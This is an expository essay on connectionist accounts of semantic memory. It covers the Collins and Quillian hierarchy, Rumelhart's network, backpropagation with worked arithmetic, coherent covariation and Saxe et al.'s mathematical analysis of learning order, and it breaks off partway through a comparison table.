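# Connectionist accounts of semantic memory: how learned connection weights encode concepts, and whether such models explain the mind

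## What is semantic memory, and what must a theory of it explain?

Semantic memory is a person's general knowledge of what words mean, what kinds of things there are, and what properties those things have. It includes knowing that canaries sing, that oaks are trees and that bananas peel easily. Psychologists contrast it with episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life. In *Semantic memory*, Kumar (2020) gives the example that remembering you saw an ostrich at the zoo last month is episodic, while knowing what an ostrich is and what it looks like is semantic.

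According to connectionist theories, this general knowledge is stored in the strengths of connections between many simple processing units, and people acquire it slowly as experience adjusts those strengths. These theories developed in opposition to an older view, in which the mind stores facts in something like a filing system. That view is clear and simple, but parts of it are plainly wrong, and much of the later research has tried to address its failures.

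### Knowing and remembering

Endel Tulving gave the distinction between semantic and episodic memory its modern form in a 1972 chapter. In 1987, he traced it to a March 1971 conference in Pittsburgh, where three groups of speakers discussed "semantic memory", a term they had borrowed from Ross Quillian's unpublished dissertation. Tulving thought this was different from the kind of memory psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885. He named that kind "episodic memory" after finding the phrase "nonepisodic memory" in a book by S. Munsat.

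Tulving's definition of semantic memory changed over time, as Renoult and Rugg recount in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. He first described it as "a mental thesaurus", the knowledge a person needs to use language, but later allowed that people acquire some of it without language. He first offered the distinction between episodic and semantic memory as a convenience, and only in 1983 argued that the two systems work by partly different principles. Even then, he thought that they interact nearly all the time.

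According to the 1972 chapter, semantic memory keeps no record of how its contents were acquired. An experimenter who asks people to recall a list knows what they studied, but nobody knows which experiences taught a given adult that canaries are yellow. Anyone who models how people learn general knowledge therefore has to make assumptions about the learner's experience as well as about the learner.

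Kumar cites early studies of patients with amnesia who picked up new general knowledge without any memory of having learned it, which suggests some independence between semantic and episodic memory in the brain. But the review *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* notes that reports of new semantic learning in amnesia range from profound impairment to full preservation. It is safest to treat the two kinds of memory as different in content and partly separate in mechanism.

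### A filing system for facts

Quillian proposed in the 1960s that the mind arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and in 1969 Allan Collins and Quillian tested the proposal experimentally. Rogers and McClelland (2003) begin their connectionist theory in *Semantic Cognition* from this hierarchical model. In the model, each node stands for one concept, and labelled links connect the nodes. "ISA" links run upwards from canary to bird, from bird to animal and from animal to living thing, while other links ("can", "has", "is") attach properties to nodes.

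Each property is stored at the highest node it applies to. "Can sing" and "is yellow" belong to canary, "can fly" and "has feathers" to bird, "can move" and "has skin" to animal, and "can grow" to living thing.

To answer the question "can a canary move?", the model starts at the canary node, which stores singing and yellowness but not moving. It follows the ISA link up to bird, which stores wings, feathers and flight, but also not moving. It then follows the next link up to animal, where it finds "can move". A canary is a bird and a bird is an animal, so the model answers yes after two steps up the tree.

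This design saves storage and lets new concepts inherit properties. In a tree with eight plants and animals at the bottom, "can grow" needs only one entry at the top, instead of the eight that a plain list would need. Someone who learns that a mahi-mahi is a fish can add one node under "fish" and infer that it has gills and scales and can swim.

If climbing a link takes time, the model also predicts that people will confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary has skin", because the second fact lies two links away. Collins and Quillian timed people as they judged such sentences and found the predicted order. A version of their diagram has appeared in almost every cognition textbook since, according to *Semantic Memory Redux* by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic.

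### Where the hierarchy failed

The sentences in the original experiment differed in familiarity as well as distance. "Canaries sing", for example, is more familiar than "canaries have skin". Later researchers found that people's speed depends on how frequent and typical a property is, and on how strongly it correlates with other properties. Once they controlled for such factors, the advantage of specific properties over general ones could disappear.

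This is hard to settle with familiar categories, because people have heard all their lives that whales are mammals. So Murphy and colleagues taught students invented hierarchies. In one experiment, students studied a tree diagram of nonsense names until they could reproduce it perfectly, then judged sentences about which category fell under which. They were fastest on the pairs farthest apart in the tree, by more than a second. A similar reversal appeared when people learned categories of artificial bugs with visible features.

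Only one procedure produced the pattern Collins and Quillian had predicted. Students memorised sixteen separate sentences such as "All PIMs are BOTs", without seeing the tree or any members of the categories. They then took an average of 3.3 seconds to confirm a true sentence they had learned directly, 5.3 seconds if it needed one inference and 6.9 seconds if it needed two. So people can work through a mental hierarchy link by link, but they seem to do it slowly, and when they have no other information to use. These were nonsense words learned in a single session, and mature knowledge may behave differently, but the conditions favoured the hierarchy about as much as any could.

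People confirm "a chicken is an animal" faster than "a chicken is a bird", although bird is the nearer node. They also confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", although both are one link away. This is known as the typicality effect, in which people categorize more typical examples faster. People are also slower to reject "a butterfly is a bird" than "a dolphin is a bird", which looks much more like judging resemblance than searching through links.

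Collins and Elizabeth Loftus revised the model in 1975 by letting any node connect to any other and giving the links different strengths. The revised model can accommodate the chicken, and also the knife, which has no single place in a tree because it can be a weapon, a tool or a utensil. But O'Connor, Cree and McRae (2009), in *Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network*, point out that nothing in the revised model determines which nodes connect or how strongly. A theorist can therefore set every strength by hand to fit almost any result.

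Exceptions such as the pine tree make it hard to decide where Quillian's model should store a property. Most plants have leaves, so it is economical to store "has leaves" once, at the plant node. But pines have needles. Either the pine node must include a note cancelling "has leaves", or the property must be stored separately for each leafy plant, in which case a newly learned plant no longer inherits leaves from the category. Quillian's model allowed cancelling notes, and a few of them cause little trouble. It is harder to explain how a child could build the hierarchy. The model doesn't specify which general nodes there should be, when the learner should create them, or how many exceptions a property may have before it moves down a level.

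### From resemblance to theories

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that most everyday categories have no strict definition. Their members share a family resemblance, in which features tend to occur together (beaks with feathers, feathers with wings) but no single feature is required. Other researchers turned this into a theory of processing, in which the mind stores a prototype for each category, a summary of its usual features, and assigns a new object to the category whose prototype it matches best. The prototype of a cat might include fur and being a pet, although some cats have no fur and some are not pets. A robin matches the bird prototype more closely than a chicken does, so people recognize it as a bird faster. Prototypes also explain small children's mistakes, such as refusing to call a football a ball while calling a round piggy bank one. Rosch declined to endorse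 this theory as a mechanism, and said that by "prototype" she meant only the fact that people classify typical members more easily.

Exemplar theories hold that people store traces of the individual birds they have encountered, rather than a summary. People then judge a new animal by adding up its similarity to all the stored birds and comparing the total with that for other categories. A sparrow resembles many stored birds and an ostrich very few, so exemplar theories also account for typicality effects. Exemplar models have done well in laboratory experiments where people learn artificial categories.

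Both approaches rely on similarity, and Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin criticised this reliance in 1985. How similar two things are depends on how much weight each feature gets. If stripes get enough weight, a zebra is more like a barber pole than like a horse. A theory based on similarity must therefore explain what sets the weights, which differ between kinds of things. Rogers and McClelland describe an experiment by Macario in which three- and four-year-olds learned that a toy alligator liked either to eat or to play with a certain wax object. When asked what else the alligator would like, children who thought the object was food chose another of the same colour, while those who thought it was a toy chose one of the same shape. A theory that starts from similarity seems circular here, because the child must know what kind of thing an object is to weigh its features properly, but must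 weigh its features to find out what kind of thing it is.

Murphy and Medin answered that people hold informal causal theories about the world, which make some features important and some categories coherent. Psychologists call this view the theory-theory. Frank Keil gave the example of birds, whose feathers, wings, light weight and flight help support one another as well as occurring together. A person who understands this has a reason to treat birds as a real kind. Susan Carey, another leading figure in this tradition, studied how children's understanding of living things develops.

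Rochel Gelman showed preschoolers photographs of unfamiliar objects and asked which could go up and down a hill by themselves. One three-year-old said that an echidna could because it had feet, but when asked to point to the feet, said they weren't visible. The same child denied that a metal figurine had feet while the experimenter was pointing at them. Theory-theorists take this to show an implicit belief that things need feet to move themselves. Rogers and McClelland note that a simple hierarchy of categories could also explain it, if the child first classified the echidna as an animal and then inferred that it had the features animals usually have. Their larger complaint is that no one had specified, in terms of actual processing, what a theory is, how memory stores it, or how it affects learning. That complaint seems fair, because the theory-theorists had found phenomena that similarity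 alone handles badly, but had mostly named them rather than proposed a mechanism.

### Units, weights and errors

A connectionist network consists of units, each holding a single number called its activation. In *Semantics Without Categorization*, Rogers and McClelland compare this number to the average firing rate of a population of neurons. Units pass activation to one another along connections, and each connection has a positive or negative weight that scales the activation passing through it.

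To find the activation of a unit, multiply the activation of each sending unit by the weight on its connection and add up the results. The total is the net input. An activation function then turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The usual choice is an S-shaped curve:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input))

A net input of zero gives 0.5, a large positive one gives nearly 1, and a large negative one nearly 0.

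In the simplest networks, activation flows one way through layers of units. The modeller sets the input units to describe a situation and reads the response from the output units. One or more hidden layers lie between them. The modeller chooses the number of hidden units, but learning determines what they respond to.

A representation is localist when one unit stands for one thing, as a node does in Collins and Quillian's tree. It is distributed when a pattern over many units stands for one thing, and each unit also takes part in the patterns for other things. For example, a network with three hidden units might represent a canary as (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), a robin as (0.8, 0.2, 0.9) and a salmon as (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). Because the canary and robin patterns are similar, a weight change that makes the canary pattern activate "has feathers" will make the robin pattern activate it almost as strongly, so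 the network generalises without a node for bird. Many models use both schemes, with localist units at the input and distributed patterns in the hidden layers. The research programme that explains thinking using networks with distributed patterns is called parallel distributed processing, or PDP.

The weights start out small and random, so at first every input produces much the same useless output. Training improves them by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and changes that weight slightly to reduce the error.

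A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take three input units, for wings, feathers and gills, one hidden unit, and one output unit, for flying. The example is a robin, so the inputs are 1, 1 and 0. Let the weights into the hidden unit be 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output 0.5. The forward pass runs:

- hidden net input = (1 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.1) + (0 × −0.2) = 0.4
- hidden activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.599
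- output net input = 0.599 × 0.5 = 0.299
- output activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.299)) = 0.574

Robins fly, so the target is 1 and the output falls short by 0.426. How much should the last weight change? That depends on the size of the shortfall, on how steeply the output unit responds at its present level, and on how active the sending unit was. For this activation function the steepness is the activation times one minus the activation, here 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.244. The shortfall times the steepness gives the unit's error signal, 0.104. With a learning rate of 0.5, a constant that the modeller chooses:

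weight change = 0.5 × 0.104 × 0.599 = 0.031

The weight rises from 0.5 to 0.531.

The hidden unit has no target of its own, so its error must be calculated from the output's. The output's error signal travels back across the connection, which gives the method its name. It is multiplied by the old weight (0.104 × 0.5) and then by the hidden unit's steepness (0.240), which makes 0.0125. The weights from wings and feathers each rise by half of that, about 0.006. The weight from gills does not change, because the gills unit was inactive and did not contribute to the error.

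If we run the robin through again, the output is 0.579 instead of 0.574. The gain is deliberately small because the weights used for the robin are also used for every other item. Over many epochs (passes through all the training examples), adjustments that suit many items add up and opposing adjustments cancel out.

Networks of this general kind can reproduce typicality without a hierarchy in their design. O'Connor and colleagues took 541 everyday concepts and the 2,349 features that volunteers had listed for them, leaving out statements of category membership such as "a musical instrument". They trained a network to produce the features from the words. A broader word such as "tool" was paired with the features of a hammer on one trial and those of a wrench on another. The feature units formed a single layer and fed back on one another until the pattern settled. The trained network accounted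 for people's ratings of how typical each item was of its category. However, it learned from features that adults had already put into words, which gave it a large advantage over a child. Rogers and McClelland based their theory on a network designed by David Rumelhart, which learns the facts in Collins and Quillian's tree by backpropagation.

### The findings a theory has to cover

Rogers and McClelland collect the results that they think any account of semantic memory must explain, whatever mechanism it proposes. In plain words, they are these:

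- People are quicker to classify typical members of a category than odd ones. For an odd one, such as the chicken, the broad category can come to mind before the nearer one.
- Infants tell broad kinds apart, such as animals and furniture, before narrow ones such as dogs and horses. Researchers still dispute how far the infants are going by looks alone.
- In semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, the narrow distinctions go first and the broad ones last.
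- Children nevertheless learn to *name* things at a middle level, saying "dog" before "animal" or "poodle", and adults prefer that level too. Rosch called it the basic level. A theory has to explain how the broadest categories can come first by one measure and the middle ones by another.
- Expertise changes the picture. Experts classify things in their own field as quickly at a specific level as at the basic one. Different experts also divide up the same things differently: landscapers and park workers put certain trees together as "weed" trees, a group with no biological basis.
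- Some groupings make natural categories and others do not. Everyone has a concept of dogs, and nobody has much use for one of things that are either blue or orange.
- The same feature counts for more in some domains than in others, as colour does for food, and what people already know can lead them to report features that are not in view.
- New facts spread in different ways according to what sort of fact they are. Told that a robin "has an omentum inside", older children and adults expect the same of birds in general. Told that it "likes to live in an omentum", they extend this only to a few similar birds, perhaps the small ones that nest in trees.
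- People's grasp of what causes what affects which properties they find important, easy to remember and worth generalising.

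## How does a network learn that a canary is like a robin?

In 1981 Geoffrey Hinton described a network that could store the kind of fact Quillian had put into his hierarchy, but without a hierarchy. Each fact has three parts, as in "Clyde, colour, grey", where Clyde is an elephant. Hinton gave each part its own bank of units and represented it as a pattern of activation over that bank. A fourth bank exchanged activation with the other three.

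Hinton stored a fact by setting the weights so that the fact's three patterns kept one another stable. To retrieve Clyde's colour, one sets two banks to the patterns for "Clyde" and "colour" and leaves the third bank free. Activation circulates through the fourth bank until the activity stops changing, and the third bank then holds the pattern for grey. Many facts can share the same weights, and a new fact needs no new units.

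Suppose the network has never stored the colour of a second elephant, Elmer. If Elmer's pattern overlaps a good deal with Clyde's, it sends much the same signals to the fourth bank, and the network settles on grey again. Quillian's model would reach the same answer by following a link from Elmer to elephant. Hinton's network has no unit for elephants, so the inference depends entirely on the resemblance between the two patterns. The answer depends on the relation as well as the name, so the network settles on something else when "Clyde" is paired with "size", or "colour" with the name of a human being.

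But Elmer's pattern resembled Clyde's only because Hinton had written both by hand. Rogers and McClelland point out that this sidesteps the question of where useful representations come from, which was also a problem for the hierarchy. In 1986, Hinton answered it by using backpropagation to train a one-way version of the network on the relationships in two three-generation families. Given a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "father", the network had to output the other person, here James. Each person had a single input unit, so the input didn't show who belonged to which family. After training, the network answered every training question correctly and could also complete some true relationships that Hinton had left out of the training set. Its internal patterns had come to code a person's family and generation along separate dimensions.

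### The Rumelhart network

Rumelhart simplified Hinton's second network and trained it on the facts in Collins and Quillian's tree. The version that Rogers and McClelland use has five layers:

- The Item layer has eight units, one each for pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon.
- The Relation layer has four units, for "ISA", "is", "can" and "has".
- The Representation layer has eight units, which receive activation from the Item layer only.
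- The Hidden layer combines activation from the Representation and Relation layers.
- The Attribute layer has one unit for each possible answer, including names ("bird", "canary") as well as properties ("wings", "red", "fly").

Each training example turns on one Item unit and one Relation unit. When "canary" and "can" are on, the targets are 1 for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing", and 0 for every other Attribute unit. Eight items and four relations make 32 examples. Each epoch presents all 32 in random order, and backpropagation adjusts the weights slightly after each example.

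The canary input always produces the same pattern in the Representation layer, whichever relation it is paired with. Its pattern in the Hidden layer also depends on the relation, because the network must give different answers for what a canary can do and what it has. The similarity that matters here is between the canary and robin patterns in the Representation layer.

Rumelhart thought of the inputs and outputs as the parts of a sentence. Rogers and McClelland read them more broadly, as an object, the situation in which someone meets it, and what follows. *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2007) gives the example of a small child watching a robin on a branch. A cat approaches and the robin flies off. An experienced observer would have expected this, but the child didn't and can learn from the error. On this reading, nobody needs to teach the child facts one by one, because events supply the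 targets. Modellers still chose the properties in the actual training set by hand, which is a fair but separate objection to the model.

The most important design decision is to give each item its own unit in the Item layer. Each item's input is therefore a single 1 and seven 0s, with the 1 in a different place for each item, so any two inputs differ in exactly two positions. The canary's input is as similar to the rose's as it is to the robin's. Any similarity between items in the Representation layer must come from the answers the network has learned to give.

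### From one pattern to eight

Rogers and McClelland stopped the training at several points, turned on each item in turn and recorded the eight Representation units.

After 50 epochs, all eight items produced nearly the same pattern, with activations around 0.5. After 100 epochs, the patterns for the four animals clearly differed from those for the four plants, but the animals still resembled one another, and so did the plants. After 150 epochs, every item had its own recognisable pattern. The rose's pattern resembled the daisy's and the pine's resembled the oak's, but the two flowers differed from the two trees.

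They also ran a cluster analysis on the patterns. This procedure replaces the two closest patterns with their average and repeats until only one remains. The record of these merges forms a tree. After 50 epochs, the tree was almost flat, and its few branches were random. After 100, it separated plants from animals but had little order within each group, so the oak was grouped with the rose instead of the pine. After 150, it matched Quillian's hierarchy, with separate branches for trees, flowers, birds and fish.

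The tree summarizes distances between patterns. The network itself contains no tree, has no unit for "bird" in its middle layers, and has no ISA links to follow. Similar patterns produce similar answers, so the distances between them take the place of the hierarchy.

### Why the shared properties win

At the start of training, the oak, the pine, the daisy and the salmon all produce much the same meaningless output. The oak and the pine share many properties, so the error, which is the gap between this output and the correct one, is similar for both. Backpropagation therefore moves the weights leaving their two units in similar directions. The salmon has few of those properties, so its errors are different and its weights move in a different direction. The daisy shares roots and other plant properties with the oak and the pine, so its weights mostly move with theirs. On the next pass, the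 three plants still produce similar patterns in the Representation layer, and the salmon's pattern is slightly less like theirs.

That explains why similar items end up together. To explain why birds and fish stay together for so long while plants and animals separate, we have to look at the weights on the other side of the Representation layer, which carry activation forward to the answers.

Suppose the four animals all produce the same pattern, and the units for moving, flying and singing all output 0.5. The table gives the error (target minus output) that each animal contributes.

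| Property | Canary | Robin | Salmon | Sunfish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can move | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| can fly | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| can sing | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Because all four animals share the same pattern, training on any of them adjusts the same weights. For moving, each adjustment also helps the other three. For flying, training on the birds raises the weights and training on the fish lowers them again, so an epoch produces no net change. For singing, the adjustments from the other three animals outweigh the canary's, so the network gets worse on the canary for a while. As long as the animals share one pattern, the network can do no better than output the group's average: 1 for moving, 0.5 for flying and 0.25 for singing.

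The birds and fish must therefore have different patterns before the network can learn which of them fly. Their errors do little to push the patterns apart at first, because an error is multiplied by each weight it travels back through. In the worked example of backpropagation, the weight between the hidden unit and the output unit was 0.5, so the hidden unit received half of the output unit's error. If the weight had been 0.01, it would have received only a hundredth. An output unit with no useful weights leading to it can therefore have a large error and still have almost no effect on the layers behind it. Rogers and McClelland write that error travels back much more strongly through weights "already structured to perform useful forward-mappings".

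At first the forward weights are useless and the patterns are all alike. But plants and animals differ on several properties at once (roots, skin, movement, the names "plant" and "animal"), and the weak errors from all of these push in the same direction. They add up until the two groups have slightly different patterns. The forward weights can then begin to use this difference, which lets more error back, and that error widens the difference. The same process later separates birds from fish, and finally the canary from the robin. Later mathematical work derived this order exactly for a simpler kind of network.

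Rogers and McClelland checked the explanation by measuring the error signals that reached the Representation layer for the canary input. While the network was learning to separate plants from animals, the strongest signals by far came from properties such as "can move". The signals from "can fly" and "can sing" were weak, although the network still got both wrong. Once the network had learned that canaries move, that error disappeared and no longer affected learning.

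This learning is driven by coherent covariation, the tendency of a set of properties to occur together in the same items. Wings, feathers, flight and the name "bird" covary coherently. A property that covaries with others can be learned before a more common one. In the training set, three items are yellow (the canary, the sunfish and the daisy) and only two have wings, yet the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow. It learned the canary's color at about the same time as it learned that the canary can sing. No other properties go along with being yellow, so what the network learns about a yellow daisy doesn't help it learn about a yellow fish.

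The network learns properties shared by every item fastest, but they do almost nothing to help it tell the items apart. Everything in the training set can grow, so no item reverses the weight changes caused by another. For the same reason, "can grow" pushes every item's pattern in the same direction.

### Which features should count?

Murphy and Medin's objection to theories based on similarity leads to a circular problem, because one must weight an object's features to find its category, but the right weights depend on the category. Rochel Gelman and Williams illustrated the problem in 1998 with colour, which matters a great deal for foods but hardly at all for cars.

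Theory-theorists resolve the circularity by assuming that a causal theory comes first. Rogers and McClelland think that nothing has to come first, because a network can learn which features matter and how to group the items at the same time. They designed a simulation to test this while holding everything else equal.

The training set had 16 items, identified only by numbers, and 24 properties, identified only by letters. Each item had six properties and each property belonged to four items, so all properties were equally common. Half of the properties were coherent. Items 1 to 4, for example, all had A, B and C, and no other item had any of the three. The other half were scattered, so two items that shared one of these properties usually had little else in common. There were no category names, so the network could not simply have been learning to group things by what people call them.

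If only frequency mattered, there would have been 24 equally good ways to pick out a group of four items. For example, items 3, 6, 10 and 13 also shared a property. But in five runs from different starting weights, the network's internal patterns formed groups around the coherent properties and did not group items 3, 6, 10 and 13 together. The network also learned the coherent properties quickly and the scattered ones much more slowly. This happened because making items 1 to 4 alike reduces the error on A, B and C simultaneously, whereas making items 3, 6, 10 and 13 alike would reduce the error on one property and increase it on the rest.

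A follow-up simulation added pairs of properties that always occurred together but were unrelated to any others. The network learned these faster than the scattered properties but much more slowly than the coherent ones. So reliably occurring with one other property is not enough for a property to be learned as quickly as the coherent ones. This matters because critics of learning from correlations often consider only pairs.

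People seem to be sensitive to the same difference. In an experiment by Billman and Knutson (1996), participants studied drawings of invented animals in which two of the seven attributes were strongly correlated. This correlation was equally strong for all participants, but for some of them the two attributes were also correlated with two others. Participants later saw new drawings, two at a time, and picked the one that was "the kind of thing you saw before". They were much more likely to pick the drawing with the correlated pair if the pair had belonged to the larger set.

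Ahn, Marsh and Luhmann (2002) present a harder case for the theory. They described two birds to students, one that lives near the ocean and eats fish, and another that is grey and eats fish. According to earlier norms, the two properties in each description were about equally correlated among birds. But the students thought that living near the ocean was a reason for eating fish, and they judged that bird more typical. Ahn and colleagues concluded that causal knowledge counts for more than correlation. Rogers and McClelland reply that causally linked properties may also covary with many other properties, as in their simulation. That is possible, but they give no figures for which other properties covary with living near the ocean, so their reply is still a conjecture.

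The simulation also assumes that properties come in coherent groups, because Rogers and McClelland built those groups into the training set. Keil, following the philosopher Richard Boyd, had argued that the world is like this: causes tie some properties, such as those of birds, into clusters and leave gaps between the clusters. If so, a learner can pick up the clusters without understanding the causes. The importance of a feature would then be learned, as Rogers and McClelland argue in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, whereas some researchers on infancy had treated features such as legs and wheels as striking from the start.

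### Why the wiring matters

Not every network trained by backpropagation behaves this way. Under a condition that Rogers and McClelland call the convergence principle, the errors from every kind of information about an item must adjust the same set of weights somewhere in the network. In the Rumelhart network, these are the weights from the Item layer to the Representation layer. When the network makes a mistake about what a canary has, training adjusts the same weights that the network will use to answer what a canary can do.

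They compare this with other ways of wiring up the same inputs and outputs. The first is a network with a separate middle unit for each combination of item and relation, such as "canary can" or "canary has". It could learn all 32 answers, probably very quickly, but nothing it learned about "robin can" or "canary has" would affect "canary can". It would store a list of facts without generalising, and since no situation repeats exactly, a memory like that isn't much use.

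Another design gives each relation its own pool of hidden units, such as one for what things can do and one for what they have. This network can learn that wings go with feathers, because a bird has both, but not that wings go with flying, because errors in predicting the two never adjust the same weights. Similarly, the only thing a plant can do in the training set is grow, so training would never push the "can" pool to distinguish an oak from a rose, however much the "has" pool had learned about bark and petals.

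This qualifies the claim that the theory relies on general-purpose learning. The learning rule is general, and Rogers and McClelland build in no knowledge of plants or animals. But they build in a place where all the information about an item comes together, and the results depend on it. This is a much weaker assumption than an innate theory of biology, but it still concerns how the mind is organised.

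### Where does a sparrow go?

So far, the network has been trained on each item thousands of times. But people can respond sensibly to an object they have only just heard of, and the weights change far too slowly to explain that. Rogers and McClelland propose that the network can find a pattern for a new object without changing its weights. They call this technique backpropagation to representation and adapted it from Miikkulainen and Dyer (1987).

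Suppose a child who knows only the eight items sees a sparrow and hears that it is a bird. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Set the Representation units to a neutral pattern and turn on the "ISA" unit.
2. Pass activation forward and compare the output of the "bird" unit with its target of 1. Ignore all the other outputs.
3. Send the error back as far as the Representation units.
4. Change the activations of those units slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Leave every weight alone.
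5. Repeat until the error on "bird" stops changing.

Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change until the network produces "bird", whereas ordinary training changes the weights, and the activations follow from them. Because of how the weights developed, the resulting pattern of activation lies close to the patterns for the robin and the canary.

One can then hold that pattern in place and turn on the other relations, which is essentially what Rumelhart did. His network strongly activated the properties that the two familiar birds shared: wings, feathers, growing, flying and being an animal. It partly activated properties that only one of them had, such as being red or singing. It had not been trained to link any of these properties to sparrows.

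The procedure does not need the word "bird." If the child sees an unfamiliar creature flap its wings and fly away, the procedure can start from the errors on "wings" and "fly" and arrive at a similar pattern. It can also combine several facts by alternating between them in small steps, so that "is a bird" and "is small" together give a pattern for a small bird. The child does not have to classify the creature first and then look up the properties of its class.

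The technique partly makes up for things the network lacks. In a network like Hinton's, where activation runs in both directions, activation from the observed properties could produce the right pattern without it. And because each familiar item has its own input unit, a new object can't resemble an old one in the input, as a real sparrow resembles a real robin on the retina. Rogers and McClelland report similar results when they replace the single input units with overlapping patterns. They turn to a second memory system to explain how the sparrow's pattern gets stored for later use.

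Rogers and McClelland also used backpropagation to representation to revisit the circularity and the fact that a feature can matter in one domain and not in another. They extended the training set to 21 plants and animals and gave each a size and a brightness. Among the plants, all the trees were big and all the flowers small, while brightness varied within both groups. Among the animals, all the birds were bright and all the fish dull, while size varied within both groups. After training, they introduced four new objects, one for each combination of size and brightness.

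When they added that all four items had roots, the network's patterns for them grouped by size. When they added instead that all four had skin, the patterns grouped by brightness. The weights were the same in both tests. To produce "roots", a pattern has to lie among the plants, where only the tree-like patterns also produce "big" and brightness makes little difference. Among the animals, brightness matters and size makes little difference. Categorizing an item and weighting its features are not separate steps, because all the known properties act on the same pattern at once.

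The network did this using rules about size and brightness that its designers had put into the training set, and these rules aren't true of real birds and fish. The result shows that Murphy and Medin's circle can be avoided without a prior theory, but it would take evidence from children to show whether they avoid it in this way.

### What the hidden units do not reveal

The Representation layer of the Rumelhart network has no particular place that stores the fact that canaries have wings. Some connectionist models use internal units that stand for features, so one could read off that a canary has wings and doesn't have gills. In the Rumelhart network, the learned units don't stand for any property that has a name. If the third unit is at 0.8 for the canary, that number by itself doesn't mean anything. A second network that started from different random weights could settle on quite different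 numbers and give the same answers.

The patterns do encode similarity. From the eight patterns alone, one could work out that the canary is close to the robin and far from the oak, which is how the cluster analysis recovered the tree, but not that canaries have feathers or that their similarity to robins has anything to do with flying. Those properties appear only when the pattern passes through the rest of the weights together with a relation. Rogers and McClelland conclude that the only way to find out what the network has learned about canaries is to give it a question and see which Attribute units come on.

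## Why does the network learn broad distinctions before fine ones?

Rogers and McClelland explained the order of learning by measuring error signals in one network trained on one small set of facts. This left open whether a network would learn other facts in the same order, and how long the gap between learning broad and fine distinctions should be. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied both questions using a network simple enough to solve exactly, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019).

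Their network has one input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and one output unit for each property. It is linear, so each unit passes on its net input without applying the S-shaped curve. It has no Relation layer, so the input "canary" activates all the properties of canaries at once.

In a linear network, the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, because sending activation through two sets of weights gives the same result as sending it through a single set equal to their product. Saxe and colleagues could therefore compare a "deep" network, which has the hidden layer, with a "shallow" one, which connects items directly to properties. Both can store the same facts, so any difference between them must lie in how they learn.

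### Four items and seven properties

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a very small world:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, breaks a table like this into modes. Each mode has a pattern over the items, a pattern over the properties, and a single number for its strength, called the singular value. This table has four modes, with these item patterns:

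| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| 2. Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| 3. Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The property pattern works the same way. For mode 2, moving gets 0.58, flying and swimming 0.29 each, roots −0.58, and bark and petals −0.29 each. Growing gets 0 because it does not distinguish animals from plants.

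Each entry in the original table is the sum, across all modes, of the item's number times the property's number times the mode's strength. For "canary moves", modes 1 and 2 contribute 0.5 each and the other two contribute nothing, so the entry is 1.

Counting shared properties gives the strengths. The canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon, one with the oak and one with the rose. For mode 2, we add the canary's overlap with the animals (including itself) and subtract its overlap with the plants: 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The strength is the square root of that, 1.73. For mode 3, the sum is only 3 − 2 = 1, which gives a strength of 1. The animal–plant distinction is stronger because more items and more properties follow it, so the singular value measures coherent covariation.

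### How fast each mode grows

Before training, the weights are small and random, so every mode starts with a strength close to zero. Training raises each mode's strength towards its value in the data, s. Saxe and colleagues showed that the modes grow almost independently of one another if the learning rate and the starting weights are small.

Let c be how strongly the first set of weights carries a mode, and d how strongly the second set does. Then:

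τ dc/dt = d (s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c (s − cd)

The product cd is the mode's current strength in the whole network, so the bracket is the part the network has yet to learn. The constant τ sets the time scale. If each of the four items appears once per epoch, τ is one divided by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.01, τ is 100 epochs.

The bracket is multiplied by the strength of the other set of weights, so when d is close to zero, c barely changes, however large the error is. This makes precise Rogers and McClelland's point about error travelling back through weights that are not yet useful.

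If the weights start small, c and d stay roughly equal, and one equation for their product, a = cd, replaces the two:

τ da/dt = 2a (s − a)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀ and levels off at s:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

While a is still tiny, it grows like money at compound interest, at a rate proportional to s. A stronger mode therefore grows faster, and after a while even a modest difference in rates produces a very large difference in a.

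The shallow network has only one set of weights, and its equation is τ db/dt = s − b. No factor multiplies s − b, so the gap between b and s shrinks by the same fraction in a given time for every mode.

Suppose that a mode starts at a small value ε and counts as learned when it comes within ε of s. This takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) in the deep network and τ ln(s/ε) in the shallow one. With ε = 0.01, the times in units of τ are:

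| Mode | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What all four share | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 2. Animals against plants | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 3. Canary against salmon | 4.6 | 4.6 |
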